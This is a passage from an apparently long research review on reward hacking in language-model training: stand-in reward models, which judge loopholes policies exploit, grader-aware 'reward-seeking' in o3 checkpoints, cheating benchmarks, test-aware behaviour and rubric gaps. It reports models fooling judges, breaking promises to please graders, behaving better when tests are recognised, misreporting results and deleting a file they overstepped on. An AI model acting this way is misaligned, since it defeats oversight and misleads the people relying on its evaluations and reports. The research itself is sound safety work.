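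But moving further from the starting policy was not always harmful. In a separate test, Raychev and colleagues weakened the setting that holds the policy near its starting point, and the weakest setting they tried gave the best gold rating. The policies in that test may not have moved far enough for the extra freedom to hurt.

### How much pressure a given amount of data can support

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean formula for the effect of comparison data. Aouad and colleagues proposed one in September 2026. If a developer has M comparisons and allows a KL divergence of at most K, the greatest achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

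$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\, K\}}.$$

The smaller of K and log M sets the limit. If K is smaller, the policy cannot move far enough to use everything in the comparisons, and if log M is smaller, it gains nothing by moving further.

The proof models training as picking from a large pool of answers. The answers' gold scores are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and each answer has probability p of being relevant to a given prompt. The starting policy picks relevant answers without regard to their gold scores. The proof then derives one limit from the KL budget and another from the data.

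For the budget, a standard inequality from information theory restricts how much a change of K nats can raise an average. For any positive number t, it gives

$$\text{gain} \le \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}.$$

The first term shrinks and the second increases as t grows. The limit is tightest at $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where the right-hand side equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

For the data, M comparisons can involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The comparisons carry no information about any other answer, so picking one of those gains nothing on average. The policy therefore can't do better than find the best of about 2pM answers. The highest of N normally distributed scores is, on average, at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above the mean. With a small adjustment for prompts that have no relevant answers in the data, the second limit is

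$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\log(1+2pM)}.$$

Aouad and colleagues also show how to come close to these limits. A developer can take about $\sqrt{2M}$ answers and compare every pair, which gives a complete ranking. The policy then draws about $e^K$ of the relevant answers and picks the one that ranks highest. Its gain is within a constant factor of the limit. The gain can grow at the same rate when comparisons are noisy, but the constant depends on the noise level.

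The practical advice is to let the KL budget grow in line with log M. The theorem predicts only a ceiling, not the decline that Gao and colleagues measured. It describes the best result a developer can get by using the data well. Training against a real stand-in can give much worse results if the developer keeps optimizing against it.

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues had their 70-billion-parameter gold judge label up to 300,000 pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts. They trained stand-ins with 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters on datasets ranging from 600 comparisons to the full set. Each stand-in then chose among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. The researchers varied the number of answers and recorded the highest average gold score each stand-in's choices reached.

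For the smallest stand-in, the proposed curve, based on √(log M), accounted for 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for a curve based on √M and 57.1% for a straight line in M. A curve based on log M did almost as well, at 99.0%, and slightly better than the proposed curve when the researchers added noise that changed about a third of the labels. The proposed curve had a clearer advantage for the two larger stand-ins, trained on clean labels. The evidence for very slow growth is therefore stronger than the evidence for this exact formula.

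The formula implies steeply diminishing returns. Squaring the number of comparisons doubles log M and, if the KL budget also doubles, raises the achievable gain by a factor of √2, or about 41%. A developer with 1,000 comparisons would need a million to get that improvement and a trillion to double the gain. Going from 300,000 to 600,000 comparisons would raise the gain by less than 3%.

The study used only best-of-n selection and a mathematical reweighting of existing answers. It did not train a policy, and no person judged the results. The larger datasets covered more prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the results may not apply to a developer who collects more comparisons on the same prompts.

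### A training run with known answers

The declines described so far were all in scores that a model gave the answers. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, instead measured a decline against known correct answers. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on yes-or-no questions from LegalBench, a collection of legal-reasoning tasks. The stand-in was a formula that rewarded citations, legal jargon and length, regardless of whether the answer was right.

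Early in training, the reward rose as accuracy fell on 84 questions that the researchers had set aside:

| Training step | Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | −0.350 | 50.0% |
| 30 | −0.342 | 44.0% |
| 45 | −0.088 | 33.3% |

The run continued to step 476. On a larger set of 320 questions, accuracy fell from 50.0% before training to 7.2% afterward. Random guessing would score about 50% on yes-or-no questions, so poor legal reasoning doesn't explain a score of 7.2%.

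Most of the fall came from missing answers. The model was supposed to end each response with a line stating yes or no, but the share of responses with a usable answer line dropped from 90.0% to 10.9%. The formula rewarded extra length up to about 308 words, while the researchers had capped responses at 256 tokens, which is fewer than 308 words. By the end of training, responses were reaching the cap, and many may have been cut off before the answer.

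Sahoo and Shenk can't yet say how much of the fall came from this cutoff and how much from a learned habit of not answering. Testing the trained model with a higher limit would help separate the two. The trained model was right on 65.7% of the roughly 35 questions it answered, compared with 55.6% before training, but with so few answers, that difference could easily be due to chance. The experiment was also a single run, and its stand-in was much cruder than a reward model trained on human comparisons.

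## How a model in training discovers what its judge will accept

In Sahoo and Shenk's legal experiment, slightly longer answers earned slightly higher scores, so the policy could find the flaw in its stand-in gradually. Many flaws don't raise the score gradually like this. For example, an AI judge may pass an answer that consists of a single punctuation mark, but a policy won't discover this unless it writes such an answer.

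A policy can find a flaw in its judge by chance. It happens to produce an answer that exploits the flaw, the judge accepts it, and training makes similar answers more common. A more capable policy may instead use what it has learned about judges in general to produce answers that this judge seems likely to reward.

### Exposure

Training can reinforce an answer only if the policy writes it and the judge accepts it. *Which Loopholes Get Found* combines these two conditions in a quantity called *exposure*. Suppose the policy writes N answers at each training step. A share p of them follow some flawed pattern, and the judge accepts a share f of those. At the start of training, the pattern earns

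$$\text{exposure} = N \times p \times f$$

rewards per step. The share f is the judge's *false-positive rate* for that pattern. With 256 answers per step, two patterns might compare like this:

| | Pattern A | Pattern B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the policy's answers | 2% | 1% |
| Answers per step | 5.1 | 2.6 |
| Share the judge accepts | 60% | 90% |
| Rewards per step (exposure) | 3.1 | 2.3 |

The policy should exploit pattern A before pattern B because A earns a third more rewards per step. Each reward also makes A more likely to appear again, which extends its lead. A developer who tested only the judge would worry about B first, because the judge is weaker against it.

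To test this idea, the researchers trained a policy with 1.5 billion parameters on math problems. In each run, one of seven AI judges gave the rewards by comparing the policy's answer with the correct one. A rule-based program that also had the correct answers served as the final judge, and its verdicts did not affect training.

One study examined 14 patterns that earlier research had found could fool AI judges, including stray symbols, random characters, bare claims that the answer is correct and text that imitates instructions to the judge. A judge given the correct answer should reject all of these, but one with 35 billion parameters accepted a lone punctuation mark on 85% of problems.

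Only 19 of the untouched policy's 174,760 answers fitted any of the patterns, so exposure was below 0.03 even against a judge that accepts everything. The researchers therefore planted the patterns before reinforcement learning by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing some with flawed ones. They made three versions of the policy, rotating each pattern's share of the examples among 0.3%, 1.2% and 4.0%. This let them change how often the policy wrote a pattern without changing how often a judge accepted it.

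Of the 36 main runs, 12 led to exploitation. The researchers counted a pattern as exploited when the share of test answers that followed it, were wrong and got past the judge rose by at least 5 percentage points and stayed there at the next test. In all 12 runs, the policy first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure, which is the pattern's false-positive rate multiplied by how often the policy initially wrote it. That pattern had the highest false-positive rate in only six of the runs, and was the one the policy initially wrote most often in only two. In five runs, it ranked highest on neither measure.

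A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers was a poor predictor of whether the policy would exploit it. Fine-tuning one judge in the study raised its accuracy from 93.3% to 97.9%. On hard problems, the policy exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs but the original in only one of three. Fine-tuning had made the judge better at grading real attempts at a solution but more likely to accept some of the patterns.

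Six further runs were closer to the example in the table. In each, the researchers planted only two patterns, one more common and the other more acceptable to the judge. In one pair, the planted shares were 2% and 1%, and the judge accepted the patterns 61% and 90% of the time. The more common pattern won, although after fine-tuning the policy wrote it more than twice as often as the other. In another pair, the policy wrote the winning pattern less often than the other, but the judge accepted it three times as often. The pattern with the higher exposure won in all six runs.

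It also gave a rough idea of when exploitation would begin. In the main runs, patterns began to spread rapidly after receiving 234 to 804 rewards. Pattern A starts at 3.1 rewards per step, so if it averages twice that rate as it spreads, it would reach 500 rewards in about 80 steps.

Banning a known trick may not gain a developer much time. The researchers repeated four runs with a rule blocking one pattern. In the two runs where the rule blocked the pattern the policy had originally exploited, the policy began exploiting a different one only 10 or 20 steps later than before. The researchers could correctly identify the pattern exploited in the repeated run from exposure in three of the four runs, but from the false-positive rate alone in none.

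### Why only hard prompts led to exploitation

The researchers trained on two sets of problems. The starting policy had solved each hard problem once or twice in eight tries and each easy one five to seven times. All the exploitation occurred on the hard problems, even though some patterns had high exposure on the easy ones.

The likely explanation is the way GRPO scores answers relative to their group. If a judge accepts a share q of all answers and a share f of those that follow a pattern, the average advantage of the pattern's answers is roughly

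$$\frac{f-q}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}.$$

Training therefore reinforces a pattern only if the judge accepts it more often than the policy's other answers. Early in training, the more easily fooled judges accepted about 21% of answers to hard problems and 64% of answers to easy ones. Pattern A, a trick the judge accepts 60% of the time, has an average advantage of about +1.0 on hard problems and −0.1 on easy ones, where it does slightly worse than an honest attempt.

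Multiplying this average advantage by how often the policy writes the pattern gives a slightly better prediction than exposure. In the 24 runs with the four main judges, this product ranked an exploited pattern above an unexploited one 99.3% of the time, compared with 97.4% for exposure and 93.7% for the false-positive rate. It also helps explain the one wrong prediction among the runs with a blocked pattern, where the predicted winner never spread. The judge accepted that pattern on 30% of problems, barely above the 26% acceptance rate for all answers, so its average advantage was small.

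The hard and easy sets also drew on different mixes of problem sources, so difficulty may not account for the whole difference.

### Why another pattern can take over

Exposure describes the starting policy, so it predicts only which flaw the policy exploits first. Suppose pattern A has spread until it fills nearly every group of answers. The judge now accepts about 60% of each group, so A no longer does better than average. If the judge accepts pattern B 90% of the time and the policy still writes B occasionally, those answers get a large advantage, and training begins to replace A with B.

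In three of the four runs in which the winner had started out more common but less acceptable to the judge, the rival pattern took off 10, 20 and 130 steps later and had replaced the winner by step 300. In the fourth run, the policy had stopped writing the rival pattern, so training could not reinforce it. A developer who fixes only the flaw with the highest exposure may therefore encounter the others later in the same run.

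The evidence for exposure is strong within this experiment, but the experiment is narrow. The policy was small, each run lasted 300 steps, and the flawed examples made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning data in the main runs. The 12 successful predictions also came from only three starting policies, so they are not 12 independent tests. In the three control runs without planted patterns, the policy exploited nothing. A larger policy might find flaws that nobody has listed, and a developer can't calculate exposure for a pattern without knowing to look for it.

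### Wrong answers that look right

Ordinary mistakes are harder to catch than crude patterns such as stray symbols, and a policy makes many of them without any planted examples. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained policies with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters on grade-school math. The AI judges saw the problem and the proposed solution but not the correct answer, and gave one-word verdicts. The final judge was a program that compared each solution's final number with the known answer.

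In one accepted solution, the policy correctly worked out that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then added these up to 31 instead of 41. The judge, a model with 7 billion parameters, gave the solution a high score. The solution contains no unusual wording, so a reader has to redo the sum to notice the error.

Such answers are rewarded often from the start. When the 0.5-billion-parameter policy faced a 3-billion-parameter judge, about 76% of its 64 answers per step were wrong at first, and the judge accepted about 27% of those, or roughly 13 per step. These accepted answers don't form a single pattern, so the figure isn't directly comparable with the exposures above, but Wang had no need to plant anything because the judge already accepted so many wrong answers.

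After 150 steps, this judge accepted 91% of the policy's answers to a fixed set of test problems, up from 57%, while 25% of the answers were correct, down from 33%. With the most easily fooled judge, which had 1 billion parameters, acceptance reached 100% and accuracy fell to 2%.

Wang also trained both policies with the correct answers as the reward. The larger policy's accuracy rose by 5.4 percentage points, so the AI judges had probably kept it from improving. The smaller policy gained only 2.2 points, which could be chance. Something other than the AI judges may therefore have kept it from improving, although that doesn't explain why its accuracy fell so far under some judges.

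### What sets the depth and pace

Some researchers expect a policy to fool its judge more quickly when the judge's lead in ability is smaller. The judge's own quality may instead matter most, regardless of the policy. These ideas are hard to separate because a better judge usually also has a larger lead. Wang therefore trained two policies against overlapping sets of judges, so that some pairings combined a large lead with a mediocre judge.

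Wang measured how much of the available room for error a policy had used. If a judge accepts 20% of wrong answers before training and 60% later, it has moved halfway from 20% to 100%, and the "fooled fraction" is 0.5. Two comparisons, chosen before most of the runs in them had taken place, gave these results:

| Policy parameters | Judge parameters | Judge's size relative to policy | Steps to a fooled fraction of 0.5 | Fooled fraction late in training |
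|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 3 billion | 6.3 times | 26 | 0.82 |
| 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 4.9 times | 90 | 0.41 |
| 0.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 3.1 times | 19 | 0.98 |
| 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 2.0 times | 37 | 0.65 |

In the top two rows, the policy trained against the smaller judge reached the halfway mark 3.5 times sooner than the policy trained against the larger one, even though the smaller judge had the larger lead. The bottom two rows show the same pattern, so the judge's lead did not set the pace.

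Across 12 pairings of judge and policy, judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training tended to be fooled less by the end (correlation −0.69). Within each family of models, the larger judge was also fooled less. Across families, though, size did not reliably predict how much a judge was fooled. Against the same small policy, three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters ended with fooled fractions of 0.37, 0.67 and 0.85.

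Twelve pairings are too few to rule out an effect of the judge's lead on either depth or pace, as Wang acknowledges. The study also provides little evidence about judges weaker than the policy, the more worrying case as models improve, because only one judge was smaller than its policy and it solved the problems about as well as the policy did.

### Acting on beliefs about the judge

A policy that can predict its judge's verdict could exploit a flaw the first time it has the opportunity, rather than having to discover each flaw by chance. For example, it might find the grading program among its files and write an answer to suit that program.

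Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call the underlying tendency *reward-seeking* in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. OpenAI published their post on July 21, 2026, and most of the researchers work at Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models. They define a reward-seeking model as one that has some internal representation of its grader and adjusts its behavior to what it believes the grader rewards. The grader can be a stand-in judge in training, the scorer of a later test, or a system that monitors the model in use.

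In one test, the user asked for a random odd number, but stray text in the prompt indicated that a grader would reward even numbers. A version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 from late in its training reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4.

Reward-seeking and exploiting a flaw can each occur without the other. A model may have learned to skip difficult software tests simply because training rewarded skipping them. It exploits a flaw out of habit, without any representation of a grader. A reward-seeking model, on the other hand, may behave perfectly as long as it expects graders to reward good behavior. Such a model looks the same as one that aims to fulfill the user's request, except when the grader rewards something other than what the user wants.

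### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues tested for reward-seeking by using further training to change a model's beliefs about what its grader rewards. Stating this in the prompt and checking whether the model complies is the more obvious method, but a capable model may recognize it as a test. The team generated thousands of artificial documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers, in which a fictional grader rewarded one style of computer code. The documents never described how AI models responded, so the model had no example to imitate.

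A single set of documents would not have been enough. If a model learns that graders favor a certain style and starts using it, it may have concluded that users like that style too. So the documents also described another party, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, that preferred the opposite. The researchers trained two copies of the model. In one copy's documents, the grader favored style f and the other party opposed it, while in the other copy's documents the two preferences were reversed. The measure of reward-seeking is

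$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(\text{grader favors } f) - \text{rate}_f(\text{grader opposes } f),$$

where each rate is how often that copy uses f. Suppose the copies use f in 80% and 30% of their programs. The grader gap is then 50 percentage points. A model that ignored both parties would have a gap of zero, and one that sided with users against the grader would have a negative gap.

The styles were matters of taste, such as single or double quotation marks, so neither choice made the program better. To check the method, the researchers trained one version of an open model to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the gaps matched the party each version had learned to please.

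They also tested models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained to cheat. One had an average grader gap of 86 points, up from 33 before that training. The gap changed much less for another model, which Redwood thought had picked up the habit less strongly. Learning to exploit flaws may therefore make a model more reward-seeking in general, although two models are not much evidence.

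### How reward-seeking changed during o3's training

The main experiment used several checkpoints, or saved versions, of o3 from a training run that focused on capabilities. The grader gap, averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, rose between the early and late checkpoints. The gaps changed much less when the documents instead set users against OpenAI's leadership, or either of them against a fictional European law. Training had made o3 more responsive to graders rather than to authority in general, although the size of the effect varied by task.

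The researchers then replaced coding style with a choice between honesty and finishing the job. The model promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it could not complete the task without it. One copy had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. The full paper, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues' *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), gives these rates of promise-breaking:

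| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap between the two copies grew from 16 points to 78. At the late checkpoint, the model usually followed the grader and went against OpenAI's leadership in both conditions, even when that meant being more honest than the fictional leadership wanted. The documents about honesty accounted for most of the gap, since the late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before any of this extra training.

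These checkpoints had received no safety training and were never available to users, so the rates don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. Højmark and colleagues also limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested, and can't rule out that some unnoticed feature of the documents favored the grader.

Evidence from other companies' models is less direct. Højmark and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, on monitoring the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8. The monitor found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. Awareness of a grader doesn't prove that the model is trying to please it. *Benevolent Schemers and Where to Find Them* (N8 Programs, 2026) describes a more suggestive case, in which Claude Fable 5.2 recognized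 during training that a published answer was wrong but suspected that the answer key would still reward it. This is a single anecdote from a discussion forum, so it is weak evidence by itself.

If reward-seeking becomes common, exposure will predict less of what a policy will exploit. Exposure depends on how often the starting policy writes a flawed answer. A policy that responds to clues about its grader might almost never write that answer in the developer's samples, then write it routinely in a setting where the clues suggest the grader will reward it.

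### How often current models cheat

In December 2026, Gray Swan, a company that tests AI safety and security, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public comparison of models. Its reward-hacking test measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The scenarios span 11 environments, and each variant runs five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one case, an agent asked to free up shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using.

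The results cover 20 models, including these:

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

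The figures for the two Claude models and Grok come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the launch. OpenAI and Anthropic developed the seven models with the lowest cheating rates. Some leading models rarely cheat on these tasks, so frequent cheating is not an unavoidable result of current training methods. The test does not show whether a model cheats out of habit or because it is seeking reward. The tasks are mostly everyday ones, and the rates don't measure behavior in higher-stakes settings, though Cawley's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (2026) relays the view that cheating on everyday tasks is a warning about those settings.

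### Behavior that changes under test

All these rates come from tests, and a model that recognizes a test may behave better than usual. In November 2026, peralice (*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*) took a task that offered a tempting way to cheat and added an opening line that identified it as part of a benchmark of agent behavior.

| Model | Cheating without the line | Cheating with the line |
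|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The older model hardly reacted, while Fable 5.2 cheated about a fifth as often. peralice spent a couple of days on this work, used a single artificial environment, and calls the findings very tentative. After a reader's comment, peralice also withdrew the post's original title, which described Fable 5.2 as paranoid. The change in behavior doesn't establish a motive. Fable 5.2 may have been trying to please a grader, or it may have taken the extra line as a hint about what the user wanted.

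Across a benchmark that peralice's group is still developing, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30%. Gray Swan found a rate of 4.1% for both. A cheating rate therefore depends heavily on the choice of tasks, and so can the difference between two models' rates.

Anthropic examined Claude Mythos 5.2's internal activity during safety audits to look for the effect of test awareness. An AI judge found that the model had treated the situation as a test, and let this shape a substantive choice, in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company says little about how this changes the model's behavior, or in which direction. Without that information, outsiders can't tell how much to adjust the audit results.

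The same problem can undermine a check by the final judge. Suppose a model cheats on 34% of ordinary tasks but on only 7% of those it recognizes as tests. An expert who reviews 1,000 recognizable tests and catches every case of cheating will find about 70. The expert would then expect about 70 cases in the next 1,000 ordinary tasks, but the true number would be about 340. Reviewing more tests would only make the estimate of the 7% rate more precise.

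The final judge's cases therefore need to come from ordinary work, or from tests that the model can't tell apart from it. One way is to choose the cases at random after the model has finished them, so that it can't know beforehand which ones the judge will review. Removing the word "test" from a prompt may not be enough, because a model can recognize an artificial setting from its other details.

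The judge has to examine the work itself, not just the model's account of it. When peralice first read the runs that an automated grader had marked as cheating, Fable 5.2's account of its solutions was convincing enough to suggest that the grader was wrong. Comparing that account with the code showed that the model had misreported some of the numbers it used, and that the differences mattered.

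## Whether stronger AI judges close the gap

If policies exploit their judges' mistakes, a judge that makes fewer mistakes should help, and some evidence suggests that it does. Gao and colleagues' larger reward models withstood more optimization pressure than their smaller ones, and in Wang's grade-school math experiments, policies fooled the more accurate judges less. If that trend continued, the problem would shrink as AI judges improved.

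A better judge fixes only errors in applying the rubric, not gaps in the rubric itself. If a judge credits an explanation that the answer only hints at, a more careful judge would catch the mistake. But if an answer meets every criterion and also contains an invented statistic, even a perfect judge would give it full marks when no criterion covers invented facts.

Researchers can distinguish a misapplied rubric from an incomplete one by changing either the judge or the rubric and keeping the other fixed. If two judges apply the same rubric to the same answer and disagree, at least one has misapplied it. The rubric probably omits something if the same judges reverse their verdict when they grade without it.

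### One rubric, two judges

Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI, an AI data company, made both comparisons in May 2026. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on 12,519 medical prompts and 19,806 science prompts, each with its own rubric. In each field, they did one run with rewards from a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and another with rewards from a strong judge (GPT-OSS-120B). The strong judge costs much more to run, which is partly why developers still use weak ones.

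A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 served as the gold judge. It applied the same rubrics to the same answers but had no influence on training. On the untrained model's answers, the strong judge agreed with the panel's majority on 92.1% of criteria in both medicine and science. The weak judge agreed on 82.9% in medicine and 75.8% in science, and most of its errors were in the answer's favor.

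Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had credited since the previous check. The *exploitation rate* is the share of this new credit that the panel unanimously rejects:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\text{weight of new credits that all three panel members reject}}{\text{weight of all new credits}}.$$

If the new credits are worth 50 points and all three panel members reject 20 of those points, the rate is 40%. A criterion doesn't count as exploited if even one panel member accepts it, which keeps the rate low.

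| Field | Training judge | Agreement with panel before training | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Weak | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science | Weak | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine | Strong | 92.1% | Stayed between 15% and 21% |
| Science | Strong | 92.1% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

A larger policy did not help. With the weak medical judge, policies with 14 billion and 32 billion parameters also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points, although the panel gave their answers higher scores overall.

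If a judge makes a steady number of mistakes, the exploitation rate rises as real progress slows, because the mistakes form a larger share of new credits. This can't fully explain the rise here, because the weak judge's score kept rising after the panel's had peaked. The weak judge's score therefore didn't show when to stop, although a measure based on the policy's own probabilities did. *Rubric Dropout* reports a similar divergence between a training judge and a stronger judge from another model family.

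Mahmoud and colleagues also tested the medical models on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. GPT-4.1 did the grading, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Training step | Trained with the weak judge | Trained with the strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| 200 | 0.293 | 0.303 |
| 350 | 0.285 | 0.319 |
| 450 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

The policy trained against the weak judge got worse after step 200 but still finished well above its starting score. Much of what it learned was useful, even though most of the credit the judge gave it late in training was false.

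### How the judges went wrong

The four runs produced 53,447 cases in which the training judge credited a criterion and the whole panel rejected it. GPT-5.4 described the reason for each error, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into types:

| What the judge did | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Accepted part of a requirement, such as two symptoms when the criterion asked for three | 36.0% |
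| Credited a claim or reason that the answer never stated | 34.6% |
| Accepted a related idea, or a mention of the topic, instead of the specific claim | 29.4% |

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of errors was nearly the same for both and barely changed during training. The policies wrote more and more near misses rather than discovering an unusual trick like the lone punctuation mark. Any model produces near misses often, so this kind of flaw has high exposure from the start.

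Some of the strong judge's remaining errors may not be real, because the panel may sometimes be wrong when the two disagree. Measured against human experts, the strong judge did about as well as the panel's members, with macro-F1 scores of 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science. The panel's unanimous verdicts scored 80.5 and 80.3. The weak judge scored lower, at 76.3 and 74.5, so the contrast between the two training judges is better supported.

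### What the rubric leaves out

The researchers next compared the original model with the final medical model from the run with the strong judge. The panel's three models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they rated the answers without them.

Their ratings without the rubrics, on a scale from 1 to 7, show what had changed:

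| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

One possible reason is that the rubrics mostly reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Criteria of that kind made up 90.2% of the rubrics' weight, while criteria that penalize errors or unwanted content made up only 8.6%. It is easier to list what a good answer should mention than to list every way an answer could be misleading or bloated.

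Training changed the model's performance in line with the weights. The trained model met 42.5% of the criteria for including something, up from 27.6%, while its score on avoiding problems fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Its score on safety disclaimers improved most, from 25.6% to 60.4%. The average answer nearly tripled in length, from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

Longer answers contained more false claims, mostly because they contained more claims. Answers that met more of the criteria for including information tended to contain more false claims, but the proportion of their claims that were false hardly changed. If one claim in ten is false, an answer with 10 claims has one error on average and an answer with 30 has three. A rubric that rewards the extra facts but doesn't penalize the extra errors will give the longer answer a higher score.

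This evidence is correlational, and each setting had only one training run. The prompt for the judges without rubrics may also have tilted the result, because it told them to count false claims and to rate a short, fully accurate answer above a long list with several errors. The study shows that the same AI judges can reach opposite verdicts under different instructions. It doesn't show which verdict people would share, because no doctor or patient compared the two models' answers.

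A stronger training judge still reduced the damage. In a comparison of all four runs, the overall quality rating in medicine fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively.

### Missing criteria when the true score is known

The gold judge in that study was a panel of models, so the panel's preferences might explain part of the result. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by using a task with an exact answer. A program allowed or blocked an AI agent's action based on ten features, such as the tool and the user's role. A 4-billion-parameter policy model had to explain each decision by citing the features responsible. Because the program had only 124,416 possible inputs, the researchers could calculate exactly which features mattered.

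The true score rewarded explanations for citing the features that mattered and penalized them for citing others. One stand-in checked only whether the cited features were enough to settle the decision. It made this check without error but did not penalize extra features. After 150 steps of training against this stand-in, its score was 0.940, while the true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. One explanation from late in training cited eight features when three settled the decision. Training on the true score instead raised it to 0.871 on average, so the task was learnable.

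All 10 repeat runs with other models and settings showed damage in the same direction, but its size varied. An AI judge did no harm when it took over identifying which features each explanation cited. Despite some errors, its readings kept better explanations ranked above worse ones, and GRPO-style training depends on that ranking.

At the same rate of misranking, overgenerous stand-ins did about 2.3 times as much damage as overstrict ones in the original runs. Overgenerous stand-ins also did more damage in the repeat runs, but the size of the difference remained uncertain.

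Real AI judges do tend to be either too lenient or too strict. In *QUBRIC*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) had people check five AI judges on 100 rubric verdicts, and agreement ranged from 75% to 86%. All 25 of DeepSeek-V3.1's errors were too lenient, while 13 of Claude Sonnet 4's 14 errors were too strict. The people could see the AI judges' verdicts while deciding, which may have raised agreement.

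### Better questions and criteria

The *QUBRIC* researchers, mostly at Amazon, found that improving the questions and rubrics could matter more than improving the judge. They rewrote vague questions as specific cases, turning a question about safe testosterone levels in men into a case about a powerlifter with a particular test result. Criteria for a specific case can state exactly what a good answer contains.

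They then trained a 32-billion-parameter model on the rewritten questions. The model's score on the difficult prompts in Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which an AI judge compares answers, rose from 71.0 to 76.5. Rubric training on the original questions lowered the score to 68.6. Replacing the 235-billion-parameter training judge with a 32-billion-parameter one left the trained model's quality essentially unchanged. Most of these scores came from AI judges, which makes them weaker evidence than human ratings would be.

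This advice is in tension with Scale AI's results. Zhang, Feng and colleagues found that AI judges agree more when a criterion contains the answer, such as "explains that water expands when it freezes because of hydrogen bonding." They agree less when a criterion asks for "a scientifically accurate explanation," because each judge must decide what is accurate. A criterion against false statements also requires that decision, so the criteria that judges apply most consistently may be the ones that don't penalize errors.

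Adding general criteria can help. When the researchers trained a shopping assistant with only question-specific criteria, it became more helpful but also repeated recommendations and invented product identifiers. Adding general criteria such as factuality largely fixed these problems. But the developers had to notice the problems first, and a more accurate judge would not have flagged them.

### Judges that reason

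Many newer AI judges write out their reasoning before giving a score. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (March 2026), Liu, Yu and colleagues at Meta and Yale tested whether this makes judges safer to train against. Their gold judge was GPT-OSS-120B, which had been the strong training judge in Scale AI's study. They used its scores, from 0 to 9, to train smaller judges with 1.7 billion to 14 billion parameters. Some of these gave a score immediately. Others first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning, then practiced predicting its scores.

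With judges that didn't reason, the gold judge's scores followed the familiar rise and fall, collapsing while policies earned nearly perfect scores from the judges they were trained against. Larger judges raised the peak and delayed the decline but did not prevent the collapse. A penalty for drifting from the starting model didn't prevent it either, nor did rubrics written by the gold judge.

With reasoning judges of 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, the gold judge's scores kept rising, slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then sharply. By the measure used in most experiments on this subject, these judges had solved the problem.

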